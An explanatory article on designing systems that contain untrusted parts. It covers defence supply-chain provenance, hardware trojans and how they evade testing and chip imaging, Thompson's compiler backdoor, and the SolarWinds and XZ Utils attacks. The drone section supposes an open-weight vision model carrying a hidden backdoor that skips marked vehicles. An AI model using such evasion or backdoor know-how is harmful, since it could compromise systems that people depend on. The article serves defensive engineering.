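# Trusted and untrusted components in AI and defence systems

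## Trusted parts, untrusted parts and why systems mix them

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose misbehaviour would break the system's security, whether or not it deserves that trust. A component is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it behaves as required. An untrusted component is one that the design assumes may behave in any way, including maliciously. Computers, aircraft and weapons commonly mix all of these, because few builders make all their own chips, software and AI models. Several branches of engineering, from chip inspection to operating system design, work on keeping a possibly hostile part from compromising the whole system.

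A part can be trusted without being trustworthy. Customers of Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, relied on its devices to protect their traffic, but in 2015 the company found that someone had inserted hidden code into them. The Defense Science Board (2017), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, cited the case in a report on cyber supply chains. It also cited Volkswagen, whose cars polluted far more on the road than in emissions tests, when their firmware switched to a clean mode. The cars' maker was known, so a full record of a part's origin, its provenance, does not prove that the part behaves well.

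Robotic arms became an untrusted part of the factory that assembles the F-35 fighter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the case in *Defense Industrial Base* (2025). Officials on a site visit discovered that the arms came from a German manufacturer now under Chinese ownership. They found no effect on the aircraft's safety or quality, but they did find cybersecurity concerns, and the contractor, Lockheed Martin, disconnected the robots from the internet. The factory then no longer had to trust the arms with an internet connection, though it still trusted them to do the assembly work well.

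Trust is always for some purpose, and engineers usually group these purposes under three properties. Confidentiality means information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means data and actions are correct and nobody has altered them without authority. Availability means the system delivers its service when its users need it. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security rules to hold, and it can differ between properties within a single machine.

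### A drone with doubtful parts

The builder of a small reconnaissance drone might design the flight controller, the computer that keeps the aircraft stable and steers it, but get the camera from a foreign factory. A commercial processor might handle the pictures and run an open-weight vision model. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download.

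It is realistic for a defence system to mix trusted and untrusted parts. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an article on the geopolitics of software, describes a drone whose images pass through OpenCV, an open-source vision library, and then through machine-learning frameworks that need hundreds of further packages from developers around the world. Forces in Ukraine increasingly use this kind of vision software to recognise targets and guide drones.

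| Part | What it could leak | What it could corrupt | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign camera | The drone's location, hidden in the picture data or sent by a concealed radio | The picture: it could replay old frames as live ones or erase an object | The view, by going dark over a chosen place |
| Commercial processor | Anything it handles, such as images, routes and encryption keys | Any result it computes, including the vision model's | All image processing, by halting or by running too slowly to be useful |
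| Open-weight vision model | What it has seen, coded into the detections it reports | The detections: it could overlook every vehicle that bears a certain mark | Useful reporting, by returning nothing or a flood of false alarms |

Confinement deals with much of this. If the camera's data has no route to the outside, information hidden in it cannot leak. If the flight controller rejects every command that would take the aircraft outside its assigned area, a corrupted processor cannot fly it away. But confinement cannot make a part do its job. If the camera stops working, the drone has no pictures, however well the builder has isolated the camera. The only remedies are a second source of pictures or a mission that can do without them.

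The drone's trusted computing base depends on which rule is being enforced. For the rule that the aircraft stays inside its area, the base consists of the flight controller, the sensors it navigates by and the motors. For the rule that no outsider sees the pictures, it also includes the camera and the processor, because both handle the pictures unencrypted. Designers try to keep the base small because they need good evidence about every part in it, and that evidence takes a lot of work to gather.

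### The exact requirement

Let U be the untrusted part, T everything else in the system, and B the set of all behaviours that U could show. The system has a security property P only if:

*for every behaviour u in B, T combined with u satisfies P.*

B includes much more than the functions listed in a product's manual. It also contains undocumented commands, correct answers whose timing leaks information, a wrong answer to one input in a billion, and no answer at all. Because U may give no answer, no choice of T can guarantee a result that only U can supply, as in the drone's camera problem. The designer fixes T first, and whoever controls U may then choose u with full knowledge of the design.

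An older definition includes the same requirement. *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a National Research Council study for two US defence agencies, defined a trustworthy networked system as one that does what its users require despite disruption, human error and attack, and does nothing else. Tests can give decent evidence that a system does what its users require, but it is much harder to show that it does nothing else, because there is no list of the other things it might do. A trigger, the input or condition that sets off hidden behaviour, might be a radio pulse of a particular length, a combination of place, time, temperature and vibration, or a pattern of replies from a connected device. The Defense Science Board's task force concluded that nobody could ever list or test all such circumstances.

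### Why random faults are easier

Engineers had long known how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The classic result is that of the mathematician von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that reached print in 1956. He imagined a network of simple elements, each of which outputs whatever the majority of its three inputs say, and each of which malfunctions with a fixed probability ε. His method is to build the network three times, feed every copy the same data and let a further majority element vote on the results. If each copy is wrong with probability at most η, and the errors are independent, the voted result is wrong with probability at most

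η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The term 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of three copies err together, and the rest of the formula accounts for the voter's own failures. With η at 1% and ε at 0.1%, the error falls to about 0.13%. If ε is below one sixth, repeating the step brings the error down to a stable level slightly above ε. If ε is one sixth or more, the error drifts towards 50%.

That is the favourable case. Von Neumann's full construction, which could protect an arbitrary network, needed ε below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of elements for each additional layer of the network. He called this growth impractical and then proposed multiplexing, which carries every signal on a large bundle of lines and reads the bundle by the share of lines that are active. If the elements are reliable enough, a large enough bundle makes the chance of failure as small as the designer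 likes.

All of this assumes that parts fail at some fixed rate and that the errors reaching a voter are independent. Von Neumann's general bound, which does not assume independence, is ε + 3η. In the example above that is 3.1%, a worse guarantee than for a single copy.

A malicious part violates both assumptions. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that someone else can set off, has no useful failure rate because the part can pass every test and then fail every time the trigger appears. An adversary can deliberately supply an input that would occur only once in a billion random trials. Three cameras of the same make would carry the same backdoor, so they would fail together and the voter would pass on a unanimous wrong picture. Voting between parts from different suppliers can restore some independence, though how much is hard to determine. In 1999 the National Research Council noted that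 some commercial fault-tolerant computers already worked by replication, but judged that the potential and limits of the approach were not understood.

### Why builders do not exclude doubtful parts

Buying only parts that deserve trust is expensive. The National Research Council observed that off-the-shelf products are cheap compared with custom ones, and that their makers benefit from reaching the market first, so they tend to leave out security features that might delay them. Buyers have little reason to pay for security because they can hardly judge it, though they can judge reliability fairly easily.

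The Pentagon buys less than 1% of the world's custom chips, according to the Defense Science Board. A modern chip plant costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run, and it has to start about 500 wafers a day just to keep its process stable. The board's task force judged a Pentagon-owned plant "not a feasible expense" and asked for a long-term strategy that does not rely "exclusively on trust".

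Untrusted parts also become harder to exclude as a weapon ages. About 70% of a weapon's electronics are obsolete or out of production before it reaches the field, so maintainers later buy replacements from distributors whose records are harder to follow. The task force considered this repair supply chain the most attractive target for a sophisticated adversary, who can learn exactly where a part will go.

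It is uncertain how often adversaries have planted flaws in components. The task force called evidence of successful insertion into US weapons "scarce", though it had seen incidents that may have been failed attempts. This is weak reassurance, because a well-made insertion stays hidden until someone uses it and may then look like a design flaw. Accidental flaws are far more common. Attackers can exploit them without planting anything, and rules about who may supply parts do little against them.

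The Pentagon would also have to know where its parts come from, and mostly it does not. More than 200,000 suppliers contribute to its weapons and other goods. The main federal procurement database lists the United States as the country of origin for about 96% of what the Pentagon spent on goods from 2020 to 2024. That figure is less informative than it seems, because the database records only one country for each purchase. It can count a product as American if American components make up a little over 60% of the component cost, and it counts an off-the-shelf product as American if its final manufacture takes place in the United States. On this basis, 114 of 115 F-35 contracts were listed as American, although some of the aircraft contained Chinese magnets.

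GAO found that efforts to look deeper had produced little:

- After five years of work on the F-35, officials knew the origin of the first two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of about 40,000 parts. They estimated that they had such information for less than 10% of all the suppliers that provide components and raw materials for those parts.
- A mapping of the MQ-9 Reaper drone showed suppliers mainly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate, deeper analysis then turned up Chinese involvement in the lower tiers.
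- The Defense Logistics Agency asked 63 suppliers for data and received five complete responses.
- The Air Force tested three commercial mapping tools and found them 60% to 70% accurate.

Suppliers have reasons not to report untrusted parts. Lockheed Martin reported the magnets itself, and a Pentagon official told GAO that F-35 production and payments to the company then stopped for six months at a time, in 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon decided that the magnets posed no safety risk and issued waivers to accept the aircraft.

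President Trump's Executive Order 14415 of 20 July 2026, *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (White House, 2026), tries to force disclosure of this information. Its narrowest part applies to an existing ban on buying certain metals and magnets from adversary countries. From 1 January 2027, a contractor who wants a waiver must, in most cases, name the non-compliant source, show that it searched exhaustively for a compliant one or that none was available, and commit to a timeline for removing the non-compliant source.

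The broader part of the order gives the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write a policy requiring contractors to trace every component, including software, back to raw materials and to vet their suppliers for financial weakness, foreign control and lack of capacity. Contractors that depend on a supplier under an adversary's control would have to switch to another where one exists, or risk losing the contract. Navarro (2026), one of the president's advisers, defends the order in the opinion piece *Peace through secure supply chains*, arguing that supply chains run five or six tiers deep while the government often sees only one or two.

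Most of this is not yet in force. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the broader requirements first need further rules or contract clauses, and the order provides no new money and sets no general quota for domestic content. *Executive Order Tightens Covered Materials Waivers*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that only the waiver provisions are limited to metals and magnets, so the rest could cover a much wider range of goods. GAO had more cautiously recommended a trial of contract clauses to learn what the data would cost, because officials disagreed on whether the cost would be small or considerable. Some suppliers may refuse to share the information even under contract.

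### Restricting origin or designing for distrust

The executive order restricts origin, in that the buyer decides which countries and companies may supply a part. Of the two strategies, only this one addresses a cut-off of supply, such as China's 2024 export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two elements that military electronics need. It costs money, causes stoppages and requires a great deal of record-keeping, and it does not check how approved parts behave. The order defines an unreliable supplier by who owns, controls or influences it, a test that Juniper would have passed. Restricting the origin of software is even harder. Just Security's article argues that complete government control of software supply is neither feasible nor desirable, and recommends reserving close review of who maintains the code for the most critical systems.

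Designing for distrust means accepting a doubtful part and arranging the rest of the system so that the security properties hold whatever the part does. The builder can then choose the part on price and performance without knowing its whole supply chain. The burden shifts to engineering, which has to add hardware, weight and testing, and sometimes give up performance. Every guard the builder adds is itself a trusted part, and the Defense Science Board warned that built-in monitoring can give an attacker more to attack. This strategy also cannot supply a missing component or make a dead one work.

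Most builders will need both trusted and untrusted parts, and the trusted computing base can help them decide where to use each. The drone's flight controller chips and software are worth tracing to their makers, because nothing else in the aircraft can make up for a flaw in them. The camera could come from almost anywhere, as long as its data has no unguarded way out and the mission can continue if the camera stops working.

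## Tampered chips and what inspection finds

The drone's builder needs to know whether the chips in the flight controller are genuine. Software cannot settle this, because it runs on the chip and relies on the results the chip produces. The main concern is a hardware trojan, a backdoor built into a chip's circuitry. The US Department of Defense first raised the subject publicly in 2005, and researchers have since built several kinds of trojan to learn which inspections detect them.

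### Who can alter a chip

A chip begins as code in a hardware description language. The design house, the company whose product it will be, writes part of this code and buys the rest as ready-made blocks, such as a USB controller. Design software turns the code into logic gates, and engineers decide where each gate sits and how the wires run. The result is the layout file, an exact drawing of every layer of the chip. Most design houses don't own an advanced factory, so they send this file to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry produces masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit on silicon wafers. Other companies may test, package and distribute the chips and solder them onto boards.

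| Stage | Who has access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Design house staff, vendors of ready-made blocks | Add hidden logic to the code |
| Turning code into a layout | Makers of design software, outside layout firms | Add or change gates |
| Handing over the layout and making the chip | Anyone who can reach the files, foundry staff | Swap gates, add circuits in empty space, alter the silicon itself |
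| Testing and packaging | Test and packaging firms | Steal keys and chip identities, pass a bad chip |
| Shipping, assembly and repair | Distributors, couriers, board makers, maintainers | Replace the chip with a copy or a used one |

Some tampering at the later stages is ordinary fraud. Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe a growing trade in used chips that sellers repackage as new and cite a 2020 survey that found a 154% rise in counterfeit chips traded internationally. A drone with a worn-out chip may fail even though nobody meant to sabotage it.

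Whether an inspector finds an alteration depends on what the inspector can compare the chip with. Comparing microscope images of a finished chip with its layout file can reveal changes that the foundry made. If the trojan came in with a purchased design block, however, the layout file already contains it, so the chip matches the file. The imaging studies discussed below therefore assume that the design was clean when it left the design house.

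### Why testing misses a rare trigger

A hardware trojan usually pairs its trigger with a payload, the part that does the harm. The trigger may wait for a set time, a particular data value, or a sequence of values. A 40-bit counter in a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second goes off after about 18 minutes, but a single design test may cover only some ten million cycles, too few to set it off. The payload may leak information or corrupt a result. Researchers often choose a payload that gives an ordinary program the privileges of the operating system, because that program can then read or change almost anything on the machine.

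Functional testing feeds inputs to a chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. It works well for manufacturing defects, which tend to show up on many inputs. Suppose instead that a payload fires only when a 64-bit input has one secret value. A random test hits that value with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴, so the chance of missing it in N tests is

(1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/2⁶⁴).

A 64-bit trigger has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. A tester trying a billion random values a second would need 585 years on average to find the right one, and 405 years for an even chance. A thousand test machines would cut the average to seven months, but if the attacker made the trigger 128 bits wide, the same machines would need about 10¹⁹ years. Each additional bit takes a little more circuitry and doubles the tester's work.

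The extra circuitry in a tampered chip is the attacker's main problem. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off in which a more elaborate trigger is harder to find by testing but takes up more of the chip, draws more power and is easier to see. Much of the research on stealthy trojans is about avoiding this trade-off.

### The main kinds of trojan

The simplest method is to add logic gates. Layouts usually have gaps, which designers fill with inactive filler cells, and an attacker can put working gates there instead. Among the earlier digital trojans that Yang and colleagues cite for seizing operating system privileges, the smallest needed 25 gates. A digital version of their own trojan, with a counter as its trigger, needed 91. Functional testing can miss added gates, but an inspector can find them with a microscope, and a large enough addition may also measurably change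 the chip's power use.

Tampering that changes only the silicon itself adds no visible components. Manufacturers implant small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to control how each part of a transistor conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing the dopants in a gate can fix its output at one value without altering the wiring or the other layers that a microscope normally shows. The paper applied this method to the design of the random-number generator that supplies secret keys in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. With most of the generator's internal bits fixed, its output depended on only 32 random bits. It still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness and the chip's built-in self-test, which runs a fixed calculation and compares a short checksum of the result. Thirty-two bits allow only about 4.3 billion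 possibilities, and a computer trying a billion a second could try them all in under five seconds.

Ordinary optical inspection does not detect dopant changes, and in the generator's case functional testing doesn't either. However, Yang and colleagues point out that dopant changes can only convert existing circuits, which makes an elaborate trigger difficult to build, and a payload without a good trigger is more likely to show up in tests.

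A2, a trojan built by researchers, fits an elaborate trigger into very little space by using an analogue circuit instead of a digital counter. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge moves into a capacitor, which stores it. The charge leaks away, so only rapid, repeated switching fills the capacitor. Once it is full, the circuit flips the bit that records whether the running program has operating system privileges. The chosen wire rarely switches in ordinary software, but a specially written program can switch it rapidly.

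The trojan was manufactured in a working processor, where it took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. It worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not set it off at any of those temperatures, though a processor in service runs many more programs than that.

A2 defeats both functional testing and checks for unusual power use or delay. In simulation, the trigger drew at most about half a microwatt, while the processor used 6 to 24 milliwatts depending on the program. It slowed the wire by 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock period of about 4,000 picoseconds. Design checks that simulate only ones and zeros miss A2 because they do not model the charge on a capacitor. Inspection under a microscope might find it, because A2 puts a working circuit where the layout shows filler.

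The newest tampering method exploits the way inspectors identify gates. Designers assemble chips from a library of standard cells, each of which is a gate or a small memory element. Inspectors often photograph the chip from the back and recognise each cell by its pattern of vias, the tiny vertical contacts between layers. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) identifies cells that have the same via pattern but do opposite things, such as a buffer, which passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

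Engineers label generations of chip manufacturing in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Dorschel and colleagues compared the cells in four libraries:

- The 28 nm library had five pairs that were indistinguishable by their vias.
- The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each.
- The 65 nm library had none, but its closest pair came very near.

To show the consequences, they swapped two cells in a 28 nm layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, so that its privilege check always passed. The swap needed no new wiring. They completed the layout but did not have the chip made. Back-side imaging of the quality they studied would not detect this trojan. But the trojan has no trigger, so an ordinary program would expose it the first time it attempted a forbidden operation and succeeded. A version with a trigger would need significantly more swaps. Dopant-sensitive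 microscopy could expose some of these swaps, as well as dopant trojans, but the researchers expect that using it across a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

Researchers built all of these trojans. In the extended version of *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules*, Palumbo and Salvador (2025) point to one commercial case, a sequence of instructions that let a program gain supervisor access on VIA Technologies' C3 processor. This case shows that such a mechanism can reach the market, but a feature the maker left in its own design would look the same as sabotage.

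### What imaging found and missed

The best test of inspection so far is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used real chips from an earlier research project, one each at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Nobody can rebuild a finished chip, so the red team altered the layout files instead, which produces the same mismatch between chip and layout. In each chip's layout it made ten hidden changes at random positions, four imitating an added gate and six imitating a swapped one. In all, 40 of about 3.41 million cells differed from the layout.

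The blue team did not know what the changes were or where to look. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and had software compare every cell with the layout. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip and the comparison two to five hours.

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added gates. The three it missed were all swapped gates on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged 517 genuine cells as altered, about 0.015% of the total. A person can check 517 images by hand, so these false alarms are a nuisance but not a serious obstacle. Dirt caused some of the problems. A single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

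The blue team blamed its misses on poor images and hoped better microscopes and software would fix the problem. Dorschel and colleagues tested this by analysing the same images with a new method that compares the exact positions of the vias. The table gives both sets of results for the swapped gates.

| Chip | Cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
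| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed none of the red team's changes, though at 65 nm it mistook bright spots in the images for vias and raised thousands of false alarms. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the red team picked its swaps at random and a real attacker would pick pairs that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues tested those pairs, their method failed on the most similar pair at 90 nm and at 40 nm, and it missed most swaps among the five identical-looking pairs at 28 nm. Better images would not help much, because the via patterns are the same.

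The numbers are also small. Three finds out of six at 28 nm give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88% for the true detection rate. The study included only one 28 nm library, so the researchers' prediction that newer generations will be worse is plausible but untested.

The remedy adds little overhead if the designer applies it early. Dorschel and colleagues redid their 28 nm design without the nine cell types that make up the five pairs. The chip grew by 0.013%, timing worsened by 0.047% and power use rose by 0.022%. An attacker could still use the banned cells, but they would no longer resemble any cell in the design, so a swap would be visible. Removing every weakness from a layout is much harder. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on 7 nm layouts in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in all, tried to remove weaknesses while three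 attackers tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample and must infer the condition of the rest. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip carries the trojan and one good inspection may be enough. If someone replaced a fraction p of the chips during shipping, a sample of n chips contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of a shipment was replaced, a sample of ten has a less than 10% chance of including a replaced chip. To raise that chance to 95%, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 chips, which would take between nine months and almost two years on one microscope at the speeds in the 2023 study.

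The blue team examined areas of only one to two square millimetres. At the speed it achieved on the 28 nm chip, imaging a 100-square-millimetre processor would take about five months. Microscopes built for photographing chips would be faster, but the method is still practical only for a few critical parts.

### Detection with software and AI

A builder can also look for trojans in the code before the chip is made, the only stage at which an inspector has a good chance of finding one in a purchased block. *Trustworthy hardware from untrusted components* (2015) describes a tool that looks for wires that almost never affect other wires. For each pair of wires, it sets the other inputs to thousands of random combinations, flips one wire and counts how often the other changes. A trigger activated only by a single 64-bit value will almost never change the output, so its wires score close to zero.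 On 18 benchmark designs, the tool flagged part of every backdoor. It wrongly flagged about 8% of wires in the smallest design and less than 1% in the others.

The evidence for AI-assisted detection is weaker. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that learned detectors that do well on standard examples missed many newly made trojans. An improved detector raised the detection rate on the hardest set from 0% to 60%. A detector that misses 40% of a difficult set can help an inspector decide where to look, but it cannot show that a design is free of trojans.

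Language models have been more useful for the preparatory work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools that list what a design must protect, propose threats, and write tests and formal properties. In the paper's own trial, an AI workflow examined one block of Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator and wrote 31 test requests. In simulation, the block accepted all of them and passed 30 on to other parts of the chip without checking whether the sender had permission. The missing check is not a trojan, and whether it is a real weakness depends on what surrounds the block. The survey reports no detection rates for trojans, and Hasan and colleagues insist that simulation and formal proof must back up whatever the AI produces.

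Some researchers try to catch a trojan when it acts instead of looking for it beforehand. Palumbo and Salvador placed a small checker between a processor and its memory. When someone installs a program, the checker stores a few check bits for each instruction and its address. Whenever the processor fetches an instruction, the checker recalculates the bits and raises an alarm if they differ. The checker added less than 1% to the processor's logic, and the final design detected all 10,000 simulated trojan activations.

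However, the simulated trojans altered addresses or instructions at random. The check bits come from a published error-correcting code that uses no secret key, so an attacker who knew the design could look for a malicious instruction with matching check bits. The random trials provide little evidence of how well the check would detect such an attack.

### Disarming a trigger without finding it

Waksman and Sethumadhavan (2011), in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, proposed a way to use blocks that may contain trojans without having to find the trojans. A trojan with a trigger does nothing until the trigger arrives, so the designer can add circuits that block it. How they block it depends on the type of trigger.

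To stop a trigger that counts time, the chip cuts the power to each block at regular intervals, which erases any count. The designer picks an interval shorter than the period over which testers have checked the block. If the tests covered ten million cycles, a block running at a billion cycles a second would need a reset at least every hundredth of a second. Before each reset, the chip has to store outside the block anything it needs for its next task.

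A chip can guard against a trigger that depends on a particular input value by scrambling the inputs. A memory or a router only stores or moves data, so the chip can combine each value with a random number on the way in and reverse this on the way out. If an attacker sends the secret value, the memory or router receives something else. The chance that scrambling produces an n-bit trigger is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is negligible at 64 bits.

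Blocks that calculate need a scrambling method that survives the calculation. To square a number x, for example, the chip can multiply x by a random number y, let the untrusted block square the product, and divide by y²:

(xy)² ÷ y² = x².

The chip reorders its inputs or mixes in dummy ones to guard against a trigger that waits for a particular sequence. In a prototype microcontroller, the protective circuits added less than 8% to the chip's area. The designers found no suitable scrambling method for the adder, so they used two adders.

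This design allows the blocks to come from anyone, but it still requires trust in the added circuitry, the people who insert it and the foundry that makes it. A malicious foundry could leave the scrambling out. The method also assumes digital triggers, so it would not stop A2, which responds to how often a wire switches and needs only about a dozen switches, far fewer than fit between two resets. A trigger that responds to temperature would also get through, and a block with permanent memory could keep its count through a power cut.

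Some Trojans, like the weakened random-number generator, have no trigger to disable. A designer needs other defences against them, such as splitting a secret among chips from different makers or checking an untrusted chip's results with a trusted one.

### Choosing who makes the chips

Since inspection leaves these gaps, the Pentagon has long tried to control who makes its most sensitive chips. Under the Trusted Foundry programme, which began in 2004, it paid IBM to make them in American plants, and a Pentagon agency later accredited other companies for design, mask-making, packaging and testing. The programme depended on a few plants staying available and up to date. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which the government of Abu Dhabi owned. The programme also did not protect against trojans in purchased code, because a trusted foundry would build them into the chip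 along with the rest of the design.

In 2020 Pentagon officials announced a "zero trust" approach to microelectronics. They would stop treating a plant as safe because of its location or owner and rely instead on evidence about the chips themselves. This would let the Pentagon buy from commercial factories with more advanced technology. It also makes strong inspection evidence much more important, and the evidence for 28 nm chips, already an old generation, has the gaps described above.

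Congress still regulates printed circuit boards, the plates that carry and connect chips, by country of origin. A ban on the Pentagon buying many boards from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. To waive the ban, the secretary of defence must, among other things, find in writing that the waiver creates no significant national security concern about counterfeiting, quality or unauthorised access. The secretary can hardly make that finding responsibly without some inspection of the boards, so waiving a rule based on origin also depends on inspection.

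### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, had given to its members exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands, including bystanders. Israel had arranged for Hezbollah to buy the devices and had hidden explosives in their batteries.

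Like the trojans above, the pagers had a trigger and a payload, but the payload was physical. Encryption, scrambled inputs and a blocked route for outgoing data would not have protected the people carrying them. Under the exact requirement for untrusted parts, the set of possible behaviours has to include heat and blast as well as signals. A designer can contain heat and blast only with armour or distance, and neither is practical for a device worn on a belt.

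Taking a few of the devices apart would have been more useful than any test of how they worked. When an attacker has altered most of a shipment, even a handful of units will almost certainly include a bad one. But the inspector would have had to open the batteries as well as examine the electronics.

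## Tampered software and AI models and what inspection finds

Inspectors can compare a chip with its layout file, and they can similarly compare a program's executable with its source code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. The drone's builder could read every line of the flight controller's source code, but the drone runs the executable, so reading the source helps only if the executable matches it.

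### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), a co-creator of Unix, described in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. His argument relies partly on the fact that a program can print its own complete text, along with any extra material its author adds.

A compiler can also do things its source code no longer spells out. Thompson used the example of adding \v, C's short code for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The C compiler is itself a C program, and the existing version rejected any source that contained \v. A programmer therefore first wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiled it and installed the result. The new compiler accepted \v, so the programmer could replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number then appeared nowhere in the source, but each compiler passed it on to the next.

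Thompson's attack works the same way:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translates the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password as well as the user's own.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both rules.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
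4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, yet every newly compiled login program accepts the secret password. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source does not help, because the installed compiler puts the rules back. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects someone who uses untrusted code.

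Reading source code can reveal malicious code in it. It can't reveal hidden rules that exist only in a compiler's executable and insert malicious code into the programs it compiles. This attack can fail when programmers change the compiler so much that the rules no longer recognise it, but Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, notes that an attacker can plant several rules so that some survive. He also considered it impractical to keep reviewing the executables of large compilers in depth. AI may have made such reviews more practical. According to Just Security, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws and write exploits for them in hours instead of weeks, though finding accidental flaws is a different task from finding a carefully hidden backdoor.

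### Rebuilding and comparing

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Independent people can rebuild a program and compare their copies with the one its developer distributes. If someone has swapped the distributed file for a malicious one, the copies will differ. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has worked for more than a decade on making its packages reproducible.

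The method needs compilation to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. A compiler that writes the current time into each file is not deterministic. Wheeler found that rebuilding often fails because organisations do not record everything needed to repeat a build. The rebuilders must also have an uncorrupted compiler. If they all use Thompson's corrupted compiler, their copies will match and all contain the backdoor.

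Diverse double-compiling deals with this by bringing in a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable and S its published source. Let P be the source of A's "parent", the compiler that supposedly produced A, and let T be an unrelated compiler. The inspector compiles twice:

stage 1 = P compiled with T

stage 2 = S compiled with stage 1

The inspector then compares stage 2 with A. The stage 1 executable will have different machine instructions from the original parent, because T generates code differently. But both came from the same source, so they should do the same job and produce identical output from S. If A contains hidden rules that are not in S, stage 2 will differ from A.

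The main assumption is that T contains nothing that would affect this test. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. It also has to interpret P's language as intended, the parent compiler has to be deterministic, and the computer and comparison program must be trustworthy. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to make both compilers insert the same hidden code.

Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and tried it on four compilers. The test exposed a deliberate backdoor in one of them, a small Lisp compiler. It also worked on GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, after several failed attempts. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to review the source for malicious code.

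### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software manages computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the machines on which the company compiled Orion. When a build started, malware on those machines replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then added its genuine cryptographic signature to the update, as it did with every release. From March 2020 about 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

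The signature proved that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since signing, but it could not show whether the file had been tampered with before then. Reading the stored source code would not have revealed the tampering either, but rebuilding Orion on a separate clean machine would have produced a different file. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

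The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. An employee had noticed an unfamiliar device registered to a staff account. The backdoor had been in customers' networks for about nine months.

In February and March 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils with a backdoor. XZ Utils is a free data-compression package in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan had contributed useful work to it for about three years and gradually gained the right to publish new releases, so the attack required no break-in. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ code, and the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on those machines.

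The XZ Utils attacker hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the downloadable release package but not in the public repository where other programmers review changes. Just Security points out that a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, would have shown XZ Utils as a normal entry.

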